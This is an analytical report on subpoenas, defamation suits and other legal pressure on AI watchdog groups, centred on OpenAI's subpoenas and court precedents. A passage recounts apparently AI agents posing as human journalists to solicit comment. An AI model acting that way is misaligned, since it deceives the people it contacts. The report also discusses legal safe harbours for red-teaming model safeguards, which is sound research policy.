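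Legal Voice spent about $20,000 complying with a subpoena, and the trial judge refused to make the other side pay any of it. The appeals court reversed, holding that the sender must pay enough to make the remaining cost insignificant. It had "no trouble" finding $20,000 significant. That is more than a quarter of what The Midas Project brought in the year before its own subpoena. But the appeals court ruled more than five years after the trial judge's first order, and a small group might not be able to wait that long for its money.

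The court didn't punish the senders for asking for too much. Tashima wrote that an overbroad subpoena may sometimes result from normal advocacy, and that judges can impose sanctions for bad faith or an improper purpose. This gives some support to Jason Kwon's claim that lawyers ordinarily ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. It also means a company risks little by first demanding far too much.

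Courts elsewhere are less predictable about costs. Law360's *Fresh Takes on Seeking Costs and Fees Under Rule 45* (2019) reports that some courts consider the recipient's size and finances, while others exclude lawyers' fees, which may be most of a small group's bill. A watchdog that complies without objecting probably can't recover its costs under Rule 45, since the rule's cost protection applies only when a judge orders production.

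### Members, donors and strategy

The First Amendment gives advocacy groups a further defence. In the 1950s, Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state. The civil rights organisation refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court sided with the group because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Court reasoned that forcing a group to reveal its members can discourage people from joining as effectively as restricting the group directly.

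The most useful ruling for a watchdog facing a private company is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (Judge Fisher, 2010), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Two same-sex couples challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage demanded that the ban's official backers hand over all their communications about it with any third party, including the public and the media. OpenAI's demand for Johnston's communications about its restructuring was about as broad.

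Under the Ninth Circuit's two-step test, the group must first show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, drive away members or otherwise discourage people from taking part. In *Perry*, sworn statements from several people were enough. One campaign leader said he would be less willing to discuss strategy if his private messages might be disclosed. The court thought the evidence lacked detail but found the conclusion fairly obvious.

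The side that wants the documents must then show that they are highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored, and that it can't get the information elsewhere. The judge weighs this need against the harm. The couples lost because they could study the campaign's public messages and call expert witnesses instead.

The ruling protects private discussions of strategy and messages among the people who run a campaign, but not appeals to potential supporters, although a judge may let the group black out names. It would probably protect Encode's internal debate about how to promote SB 53, but probably not its letters to legislators.

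It is less certain whether a company can demand messages between allied groups. The ACLU of Northern California, which also had to produce documents in the case, thought the ruling protected private messages between coalition partners. It said it would hand over documents anyway so the case could move forward.

A group also has to list what it is withholding and explain why, in what lawyers call a privilege log. Musk's company X sued Media Matters, a nonprofit that criticises right-wing media, for reporting that advertisements on X had appeared beside neo-Nazi posts. X demanded the name and address of every Media Matters donor. The trial judge told Media Matters to list the documents it considered privileged, but for months it did not search for or list the documents covered by two of the requests. He then ruled that Media Matters had lost the privilege for those documents and ordered it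 to produce them.

In *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024), the Fifth Circuit put on hold the order requiring Media Matters to hand over documents about its donors. The court found Media Matters' defiance "puzzling", but it doubted that X needed to know about every donor or where they lived, and noted that Musk had threatened to pursue "anyone funding that organization". The judges relied on the ordinary requirement of proportionality and left the First Amendment question open. They observed that the Supreme Court's recent precedent concerned a demand by a state, whereas X was a private company. At a later hearing, Media Matters' lawyer argued that a judge's order to hand over documents is itself government action, Courthouse News reported.

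Johnston might have had an easier time in Oklahoma. Fisher quotes *Grandbouche v. Clancy*, a 1987 decision by the appeals court that covers the state, to show that the privilege applies even when every party in a case is private.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court strengthened these protections against state governments. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a religious group that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of most of its donors. According to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026), the justices unanimously rejected the state's argument that First Choice had suffered no injury because no court had yet ordered it to comply. They held that the burden on the group's rights begins when the demand arrives and lasts as long as the demand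 is outstanding. The attorney general's promise to keep the names confidential didn't remove that burden.

Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Supreme Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, a question he called "narrow", according to Religion Unplugged's *SCOTUS Unanimously Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers In NJ Case*. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) overstated the ruling when it reported that the state had "likely crossed the line into a First Amendment violation".

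A watchdog couldn't use the *First Choice* ruling to sue OpenAI over a subpoena, because the federal civil rights law behind that case covers only people acting for a state. It could still cite the decision when it has to show that a demand for donors' names discourages support. Watchdogs have other legal advantages when a demand comes from a government. The D.C. Circuit (2025) recounted that federal courts had temporarily blocked Missouri's and Texas's demands for information from Media Matters as likely retaliation for its speech.

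### Confidential sources

Former employees who talk to a watchdog are usually neither its members nor its donors, so the protection for associations may not cover them. The watchdog would do better to claim the reporter's privilege, which lets people who gather news withhold their sources and notes.

The United States has no federal shield law for journalists. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to excuse reporters from testifying before grand juries about crimes they had witnessed. But most federal appeals courts recognise a limited privilege in civil cases. In the Ninth Circuit, someone who wants a journalist's unpublished material, even if it isn't confidential, must generally show that it is clearly relevant to an important issue, doesn't duplicate other evidence, and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

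The journalist's privilege can cover a watchdog that isn't a news organization. In *Shoen v. Shoen* (1993), the Ninth Circuit extended it to an investigative book author after asking whether he had intended from the start to gather information for the public. Johnston could make a good case that he talked to former OpenAI employees for this purpose, since he published *The OpenAI Files*. It would be harder to argue that the privilege covers messages he sent while lobbying.

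*Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998) closely resembles a watchdog's situation. While defending itself against the government's antitrust case, Microsoft subpoenaed two business professors who weren't part of it. It wanted recordings and notes from their interviews with employees of its rival Netscape, which they had conducted for a book. The appeals court in Boston treated the professors much like journalists and refused to make them hand over the material. It reasoned that Microsoft could question Netscape's employees directly, and that breaking promises of confidentiality might discourage people from talking to researchers.

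Watchdogs that work too closely with one side may lose the privilege. In 2011, a New York appeals court upheld an order that the filmmaker Joe Berlinger give Chevron unused footage from *Crude*, his documentary about oil pollution in Ecuador. A lawyer for the people suing Chevron had asked him to make the film, and he had changed a scene at the lawyers' request. The court said he hadn't shown that he was independent. If Musk had commissioned a report on OpenAI from a nonprofit, OpenAI could have cited this ruling against the nonprofit.

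### Three kinds of request

A company will probably succeed if it asks only about links to the person it is fighting in court. For example, OpenAI could have asked each group whether Musk, his companies or anyone acting for him had paid for its work on the restructuring. Such payments would have been relevant to the harassment claim. A watchdog that had received none could have said so in a short sworn statement. It might also have argued that OpenAI should ask Musk first, since he was a party to the case, and a judge might have agreed unless OpenAI could show that Musk's answers were incomplete.

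A watchdog can much more easily resist a demand for its full donor list. The company would have to explain why it needs to know who gave $50, when it could ask only about large gifts or gifts from named people. The Fifth Circuit provisionally found such a demand disproportionate even though Media Matters was the defendant. A watchdog that isn't a party to the lawsuit should have a stronger claim to privacy. The company would have a better chance of getting information about one suspicious gift.

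Protection for confidential sources depends more on what the lawsuit is about. Former employees' names had little to do with Musk's alleged campaign, so OpenAI would have struggled to justify demanding all of them. If it sued unknown employees for leaking trade secrets, the names would be central to its case. Even then, it might have to investigate its own staff before it could get them. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court ruled that websites that had published details of an unreleased Apple product did not have to reveal their sources. Apple had questioned employees about the leak, but not under oath.

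A company may also identify a source the watchdog hasn't named. Even if a judge allows only the company's lawyers to see the documents, a lawyer who reads an interview with the name blacked out may recognise the events it describes. A watchdog should therefore object to handing over interview notes as well as names, and keep no more identifying detail than it needs.

### Defamation

A company that wants damages for a critical report can sue the watchdog for defamation, which is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later decisions, a public figure must also prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This standard is called "actual malice". Courts would very likely treat OpenAI, Sam Altman and other prominent AI companies and executives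 as public figures in a dispute about AI safety.

*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) shows how much error the standard allows. In 1970, Consumer Reports, which Consumers Union published, reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and said that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". The trial judge found that the sound had moved only along the wall between the speakers, and concluded that the engineer responsible for the review must have known the statement was false. The Supreme Court disagreed because it thought he had described what he heard badly but hadn't lied. It also held that appeals judges must examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves. Consumers Union won 14 years after the review.

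A scorecard's grades are legally safer than its factual claims. A C+ is hard to prove false, particularly if the watchdog publishes its criteria and evidence. The same is largely true of The Midas Project's claim that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke SB 53, because readers can compare the documents and reject its legal conclusion. A claim that an executive ordered staff to skip a test would be riskier. If it came from one anonymous source whom the watchdog had good reason to doubt, publishing it could be reckless.

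Being sued would also expose more of the watchdog's files. A defendant can't rely on the rules that protect non-parties from significant expense. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to ask journalists what they had thought and discussed while preparing a story, because this could help prove actual malice. A watchdog that defends itself by pointing to a confidential source may have to choose between naming the source and giving up that defence.

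### Anti-SLAPP laws

Most American states, but not the federal government, have laws against SLAPPs, which are lawsuits meant to burden a critic. California's law is among the strongest. It lets a defendant file a special motion early in the case. If the defendant shows that the lawsuit arises from speech on a public issue, the company must show that it has a reasonable chance of winning. If it can't, the judge dismisses the claim and orders the company to pay the defendant's legal fees. In state court, the motion also normally pauses demands for evidence.

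Federal courts don't apply state anti-SLAPP laws consistently. The Ninth Circuit applies parts of California's law, but the Fifth Circuit held in 2019 that Texas's law doesn't apply in federal court. A company that can choose which court to sue in may pick one that gives critics less protection.

Anti-SLAPP laws rarely help the recipient of a subpoena. California's law lets a defendant ask a judge to strike a legal claim, but a non-party who receives a subpoena faces no claim to strike. The District of Columbia has a narrow exception that lets some anonymous speakers ask a judge to quash a demand for their identity. That exception wouldn't cover a watchdog that publishes under its own name and wants to keep its emails private.

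California's anti-SLAPP law could even protect the company, because it also covers what people do in litigation. If Encode had sued OpenAI for abusing the court process, OpenAI could have filed its own anti-SLAPP motion, and Encode would have owed OpenAI's legal fees if that motion had succeeded. A watchdog is usually better off asking for its costs under Rule 45.

### Breaking the terms of use

Watchdogs that test models take a different legal risk. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, but testers have to try this to check whether the safeguards work. The company can close the tester's account and could sue for breach of contract. The Supreme Court narrowed the main federal hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so breaking a company's terms is less likely to be a crime by itself. It is less clear how the law applies to someone who uses prompts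 to get around a model's safeguards.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers for a legal promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow company rules for reporting flaws, and a technical promise not to close those researchers' accounts for such testing. Companies might worry that criminals would pose as researchers, so the paper suggests that universities or other trusted outsiders could approve researchers in advance, or that an independent process could review suspensions.

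Several major developers already had a safe harbour for ordinary security research, such as finding a flaw that exposes customers' data. These policies often didn't clearly cover tests of what a model says or does. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. A campaign group might have trouble showing that its work was academic.

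In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. It is unclear which frontier developers have adopted it, so OpenAI's broader policy is the clearest example from a frontier developer. A tester should read the current terms before relying on any company's promise.

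The government hasn't filled this gap. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered exempting AI safety researchers from the federal ban on breaking digital locks, but decided against it. It thought that many of the obstacles researchers described, including closed accounts, had little to do with the ban.

### The European Union

The European Union's 2024 directive against abusive lawsuits gives watchdogs protection that no American federal law provides. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write it into national law. It covers civil cases with a cross-border element, such as an American developer suing the French nonprofit SaferAI in Paris. The court can dismiss a clearly unfounded claim early, and the company has to show that its claim has substance. The court can also make the company provide money in advance to cover the watchdog's costs, and can penalise the company for bringing an abusive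 case.

If the developer sued SaferAI in the United States instead, French courts would have to refuse to enforce any American judgment they considered abusive under French law. SaferAI could also sue in France to recover its losses and legal costs.

The directive mainly concerns lawsuits against the critic, so it offers little direct help against a demand for evidence in someone else's case. But Rule 45 lets lawyers serve subpoenas only within the United States or, abroad, on US nationals and residents. To get documents held by French staff in Paris, OpenAI would normally have to use the slower procedures for gathering evidence in another country.

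## Whether legal pressure reduces what watchdogs publish

A watchdog can successfully resist a subpoena and still publish less afterwards, for several reasons that would each leave different evidence. It might spend its budget on lawyers, or find that no insurer will cover it. Former employees might stop talking to it. Its staff might also drop a subject out of fear, even if they could afford to continue.

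| What goes wrong | What would show it | What people have reported in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money or staff time runs short | Legal bills, cancelled projects, job cuts | Encode needed lawyers, but they worked for free |
| Insurers refuse cover | Refusals that cite the dispute, and stories dropped for lack of cover | The Midas Project says every insurer it tried refused |
| Sources are frightened | Sources who withdraw and blame the subpoena, or fewer people talking than before | Sources ask for anonymity because they fear retaliation |
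| Staff censor themselves | Shelved drafts, or messages explaining why | Encode's Nathan Calvin delayed part of his story, and a Californian dropped two ballot measures |

### Lawyers and insurance

Calvin told Field that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI could have made the process more expensive. Ray Seilie, a litigator, told NBC News that the company could have demanded a full day of testimony from Calvin as well as documents. He took OpenAI's restraint as a sign that the company was sincerely looking for links to Musk.

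The subpoenas also took attention away from the groups' work. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that journalists were covering the subpoenas instead of OpenAI's restructuring.

The Midas Project had less money to fall back on, having brought in under $75,000 the previous year. After the subpoenas, its founder, Tyler Johnston, tried to buy insurance that would help pay for lawyers in a future dispute. He told Field that every insurer turned him down, and that at least one said it was worried about the fight between OpenAI and Musk.

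This is Johnston's own account, and it leaves some doubt about how much harm the subpoenas did. He applied after receiving them, so it is unclear whether the same insurers would have covered him before. Even without the subpoenas, insurers would have been wary of a one-person group that accuses very large companies of breaking the law. The refusal that cited the dispute is much stronger evidence of harm than the refusals that gave other reasons or none.

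A hypothetical example shows why a refusal matters so much to a small group. Suppose a watchdog has a 5% chance each year of facing a $200,000 legal bill. Its average cost is 0.05 × $200,000, or $10,000 a year, which even a small group might be able to raise. But it would owe nothing in most years and the full $200,000 in a year when the bill came.

| | Small group (invented) | Large group (invented) |
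|---|---|---|
| Money in reserve | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Average legal cost per year | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Reserve after a $200,000 bill | $150,000 short | $4,800,000 |

The two groups have the same average cost, but the bill would force the small one to close. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of at least one such bill over ten years is about 40%.

Insurance solves this problem by spreading the risk. An insurer with 100 clients like this would expect about five claims a year, costing $1 million. It could charge each client $13,000 a year, which would cover the claims and leave $300,000 for expenses and profit. The small group would pay $3,000 a year more than its average cost, but it would no longer have to close because of a single bill.

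If no insurer will sell it a policy, the group can try to raise a bigger reserve or find lawyers who will work for free. Otherwise it has to reduce the 5%, and the obvious way is to avoid the stories most likely to anger a company. An insurer's refusal could therefore make a watchdog more cautious even if nobody ever sues it.

### What the subpoenaed groups did next

The Midas Project doesn't seem to have become more cautious. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and in April it published Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, an investigation that began with a tip from Calvin. Someone calling himself Michael Chen had emailed Encode to ask for comment on behalf of a news site called Acutus. Johnston could find no such reporter. He reports putting all 94 of the site's articles through AI-detection software, which flagged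 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code also included a form for giving instructions to an "AI interviewer".

Johnston linked the site to Leading the Future, a political committee that is spending heavily on the 2026 elections and is partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The link was a public relations executive who had promoted Acutus articles and whose firm worked for a company run by one of the committee's founders. Landymore called this evidence circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, Leading the Future then said that an outside contractor had used the site without the committee's knowledge and that it had dropped the contractor. Johnston later worked with the journalist Taylor Lorenz to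 connect the committee's sister organisation to two anonymous accounts on X, one of which posed as a violent opponent of AI.

The group's subject and sources did change. *The OpenAI Files* drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees, while the work on GPT-5.3-Codex and Acutus relied mostly on public documents, website code and a tip from an ally. Former employees may have become harder to reach after OpenAI asked for the names of people the group had spoken to. But Johnston may just have turned to the industry's political spending because it was an election year.

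It is too early to say how the subpoenas affected donations. American charities that use the calendar year normally file their tax returns the following May and can delay until November, so returns for 2026 won't appear until 2027. Johnston was once The Midas Project's only employee, but it has since taken on a video maker, which suggests that it doesn't have less money than before.

Encode also kept criticising OpenAI. Calvin publicly rejected the company's explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex in February and challenged it again after the Hugging Face attack in July. The Future of Life Institute, a larger group that OpenAI had also subpoenaed, gave OpenAI a C in its AI Safety Index that month.

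The San Francisco Foundation belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations. The coalition planned to step up its advocacy, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Bell told the Chronicle that OpenAI's nonprofit and its business were still tied together "at the ankles". Another member, PICO California, accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation and said it would stay in the coalition. Its director said the grant came with no special limits on advocacy.

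At least four of the seven subpoenaed nonprofits continued to criticise OpenAI or its restructuring, as did groups that had not reported a subpoena. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which co-published *The OpenAI Files*, attacked Leading the Future in May, citing The Midas Project's research. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring, was still following up on the 20 concessions OpenAI had made to the attorneys general.

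This is good evidence that the subpoenas didn't silence their best-known targets. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because groups that gave up or never started wouldn't be publishing anything. Johnston said in a post reproduced by thezvi that the demand "didn't work", but might have if he had been "just a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated".

### Sources and self-censorship

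Lapowsky interviewed 18 people for *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political strategy. Many, including a former OpenAI employee, asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. But they did talk, and they had reasons to be afraid that were unrelated to the subpoenas, such as Lehane's reputation and their own careers. To show that the subpoenas frightened sources, a watchdog would need examples of people who had agreed to talk but changed their minds after hearing about the subpoenas.

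Calvin received his subpoena in August 2025, but the public didn't learn that it covered his private messages about SB 53 until after Governor Newsom had signed the bill. Calvin said he had waited to disclose this because he didn't want to distract from the bill. The San Francisco Standard had already quoted him about the subpoena, but its article described OpenAI's questions about Musk and Zuckerberg, so readers could have thought the subpoena asked only about them.

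He seems to have delayed more as a political tactic than out of fear, although he also called the period the most stressful of his professional life and said that taking on OpenAI was "terrifying". Because of the delay, the public didn't know while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 53 that OpenAI had demanded a supporter's private messages about the bill.

The clearest example of someone giving up under pressure is Alexander Oldham, who was not part of a watchdog group. Oldham, who had worked for his family's boat business in California, proposed two ballot measures that would have created state bodies to make AI companies keep their commitments. OpenAI looked into his background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. It then asked the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces campaign finance rules, to investigate his connections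 to the technology industry. In February 2026 he withdrew both measures, citing "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether a competitor was behind the measures, though Oldham said he and his stepsister weren't close, and Anthropic said it opposed the measures too. The measures had little chance of reaching the ballot, because Oldham would have needed hundreds of thousands of signatures, which usually cost millions of dollars to collect. He said he had only wanted to raise awareness. So the pressure probably didn't change California law, but it did persuade a private citizen with no organisation behind him to drop a public proposal. Calvin and Johnston had lawyers and allies, which may be why they reacted differently.

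### Four lawsuits in other fields

OpenAI never sued its critics, but companies in other fields have sued theirs. Four of those cases show what a full lawsuit can do to a nonprofit.

| Case | Claims and money sought | Outcome | What the group published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023) | Breach of contract, unlawful access to data and related claims; at least tens of millions of dollars | A judge dismissed it in March 2024, and X appealed | More reports critical of X and its AI |
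| X Corp. v. Media Matters (2023) | Disparaging X's business and interfering with its advertisers; no fixed sum | A judge let it proceed in August 2024 | Less on some subjects, according to its staff |
| Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace (2019) | Defamation, trespass, conspiracy and other claims; hundreds of millions of dollars | A jury awarded more than $660 million in March 2025, and the judge later cut this to about $345 million | More campaigns, under threat of bankruptcy in the US |
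| Suzuki v. Consumers Union (1996) | Product disparagement; $60 million plus punitive damages | They settled in 2004 without a payment | More car tests |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate studies hate speech and false information online. After it reported that X was failing to remove hateful posts, X sued it, alleging that it had collected data in breach of the site's terms. Judge Charles Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" and dismissed it, partly under California's anti-SLAPP law.

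CCDH kept criticising X. In January 2026 it estimated that Grok, the AI model built into the site, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. By then CCDH was also under pressure from the American government. In December 2025 officials had tried to bar its British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, from the country, and a judge had temporarily blocked them from detaining him.

Media Matters did much worse after X sued it over a report on ads that appeared beside neo-Nazi posts. The group laid off at least a dozen staff in May 2024. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that it had run up about $15 million in legal fees over 20 months and had considered closing. The fees came from government investigations as well as Musk's lawsuits, so X can't have caused all the damage.

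Media Matters is also a rare case of a watchdog admitting under oath that it published less. Texas's attorney general had opened an investigation into the group within hours of X's lawsuit. When the group asked a judge to block the attorney general's demand for documents, its editor said that it had cut back its reporting on subjects connected to the investigation. The group had a reason to emphasise the harm because it wanted the demand blocked, but its editor knew what it had decided not to publish, which outsiders almost never know.

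Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, sued Greenpeace over the 2016 and 2017 protests against its Dakota Access oil pipeline. A federal judge dismissed its first case, a racketeering suit, in 2019, and the company then sued in North Dakota state court. Greenpeace USA has said it couldn't continue normal operations if it had to pay the judgment against it. It reported total assets of $23 million at the end of 2024, about a fifteenth of the reduced award. Greenpeace said it would appeal, and its international arm has sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, partly under the EU's directive against abusive lawsuits.

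Consumers Union, which published Consumer Reports, was in the best position to resist because its millions of paying readers gave it enough money to fight a long lawsuit. In 1988 it rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road car, "not acceptable" because it tipped up in sharp turns. Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine mentioned the test again. The litigation lasted eight years, and Consumers Union kept testing cars throughout.

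None of the four groups stopped publishing, but all were far bigger than The Midas Project. Media Matters' legal fees equaled 200 years of income for a group that takes in $75,000 a year. Companies also have little need to sue a very small critic, because a threatening letter might be enough. If the critic gives in to the letter, there is no court record to study.

### Counting what nobody published

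Researchers have the same difficulty, because they can't easily count articles that were never published. In *Libel and the Media* (1997), Barendt, Lustgarten and colleagues interviewed British editors, journalists and lawyers, and described two kinds of chilling effect. In the direct kind, a publisher cuts a passage or drops an article after a lawyer reads it. In the structural kind, reporters avoid certain people or companies altogether. A researcher could find the direct kind by comparing drafts with published articles, but the structural kind leaves very little to compare because there is no draft.

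One way to test for this effect is to compare places with different laws. Dent and Kenyon (2004), in *Defamation Law's Chilling Effect*, examined nearly 1,400 newspaper articles from Australia and the United States. They found that American papers, which have much stronger protection against defamation claims, made damaging allegations about politicians and companies more often. This fits the idea that the law discourages criticism. But the two countries differ in other ways, and the study couldn't show whether the allegations missing from the Australian papers would have been true.

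Another method is to compare behaviour before and after a shock. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after newspapers revealed the extent of American government surveillance in June 2013. Wikipedia counts every visit, so he had thousands of data points. Seven nonprofits that each publish a few reports a year provide far too little data for the same kind of analysis. Surveillance of readers is also a different threat from a subpoena.

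Surveys are a direct way to learn about abandoned work. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed social media researchers a few months after X sued CCDH, and Reuters reported the results in November 2023. Respondents described 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Most feared that X would sue them. But that year X had started charging high prices for its data, which would have ended many of the projects anyway. People who feel threatened may also be more likely to answer such a survey.

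Legal pressure can also bring a critic more attention. The dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas reached many people who don't normally read about nonprofit governance, and a post in which Musk used it to attack the company got almost 30 million views. Publicity like this might attract donors, volunteers and pro bono lawyers, and these benefits could outweigh what a watchdog loses. But it may also have harmed Johnston, because Landymore reports that news coverage of the dispute led insurance brokers to turn him away.

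### Whether legal risk makes watchdogs more accurate

Some people think it can be good for watchdogs to worry about lawsuits, because some of what legal pressure stops them from publishing should not be published. A false accusation can drive away a company's customers and damage the careers of people who did nothing wrong. A watchdog that might have to defend its claims in court has good reason to keep its evidence, ask the company for comment and avoid saying more than it can prove.

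The Suzuki case supports this view. The Samurai got through the magazine's usual test course without tipping, and the testers then changed the course until it tipped. They had reason to look harder because a colleague had earlier tipped one over at low speed, but an appeals court ruled that a jury could find they had set out to get a particular result. In the settlement, Consumers Union said it had never meant to imply that the car rolled over easily in routine driving. That clarification would have helped readers in 1988, but it came 16 years after the review and nine years after Suzuki stopped selling the car in the United States. The magazine withdrew its faulty car seat report within two weeks, after government tests rather than a lawsuit.

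A jury found that Greenpeace had defamed Energy Transfer, which makes it a harder case for those who want to protect watchdogs. If the jury was right, the lawsuit punished false statements, as defamation law is supposed to. But the jury also held Greenpeace liable for its part in the protests, and the damages are large enough to shut down its American organisation. A group facing that risk has reason to avoid even true statements if it might struggle to prove them to a jury.

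X's complaint against Media Matters identified a weakness in the group's methods. According to X, Media Matters used an account that followed only extremists and big brands, and refreshed the page until advertisements appeared beside the posts it wanted. X didn't deny that the advertisements had appeared there. A more careful report would have told readers how many attempts this took. Fear of a lawsuit might encourage other watchdogs to include such details, which would improve their reports, but that improvement probably didn't require $15 million in legal fees.

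Accuracy wouldn't have helped CCDH, because X didn't sue it for defamation and so never had to show that its reports were false. OpenAI's subpoenas also didn't depend on errors in what the groups had published, so The Midas Project could have rechecked every line of *The OpenAI Files* and still received one. It would have had a better chance of avoiding the subpoena by staying out of the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring.
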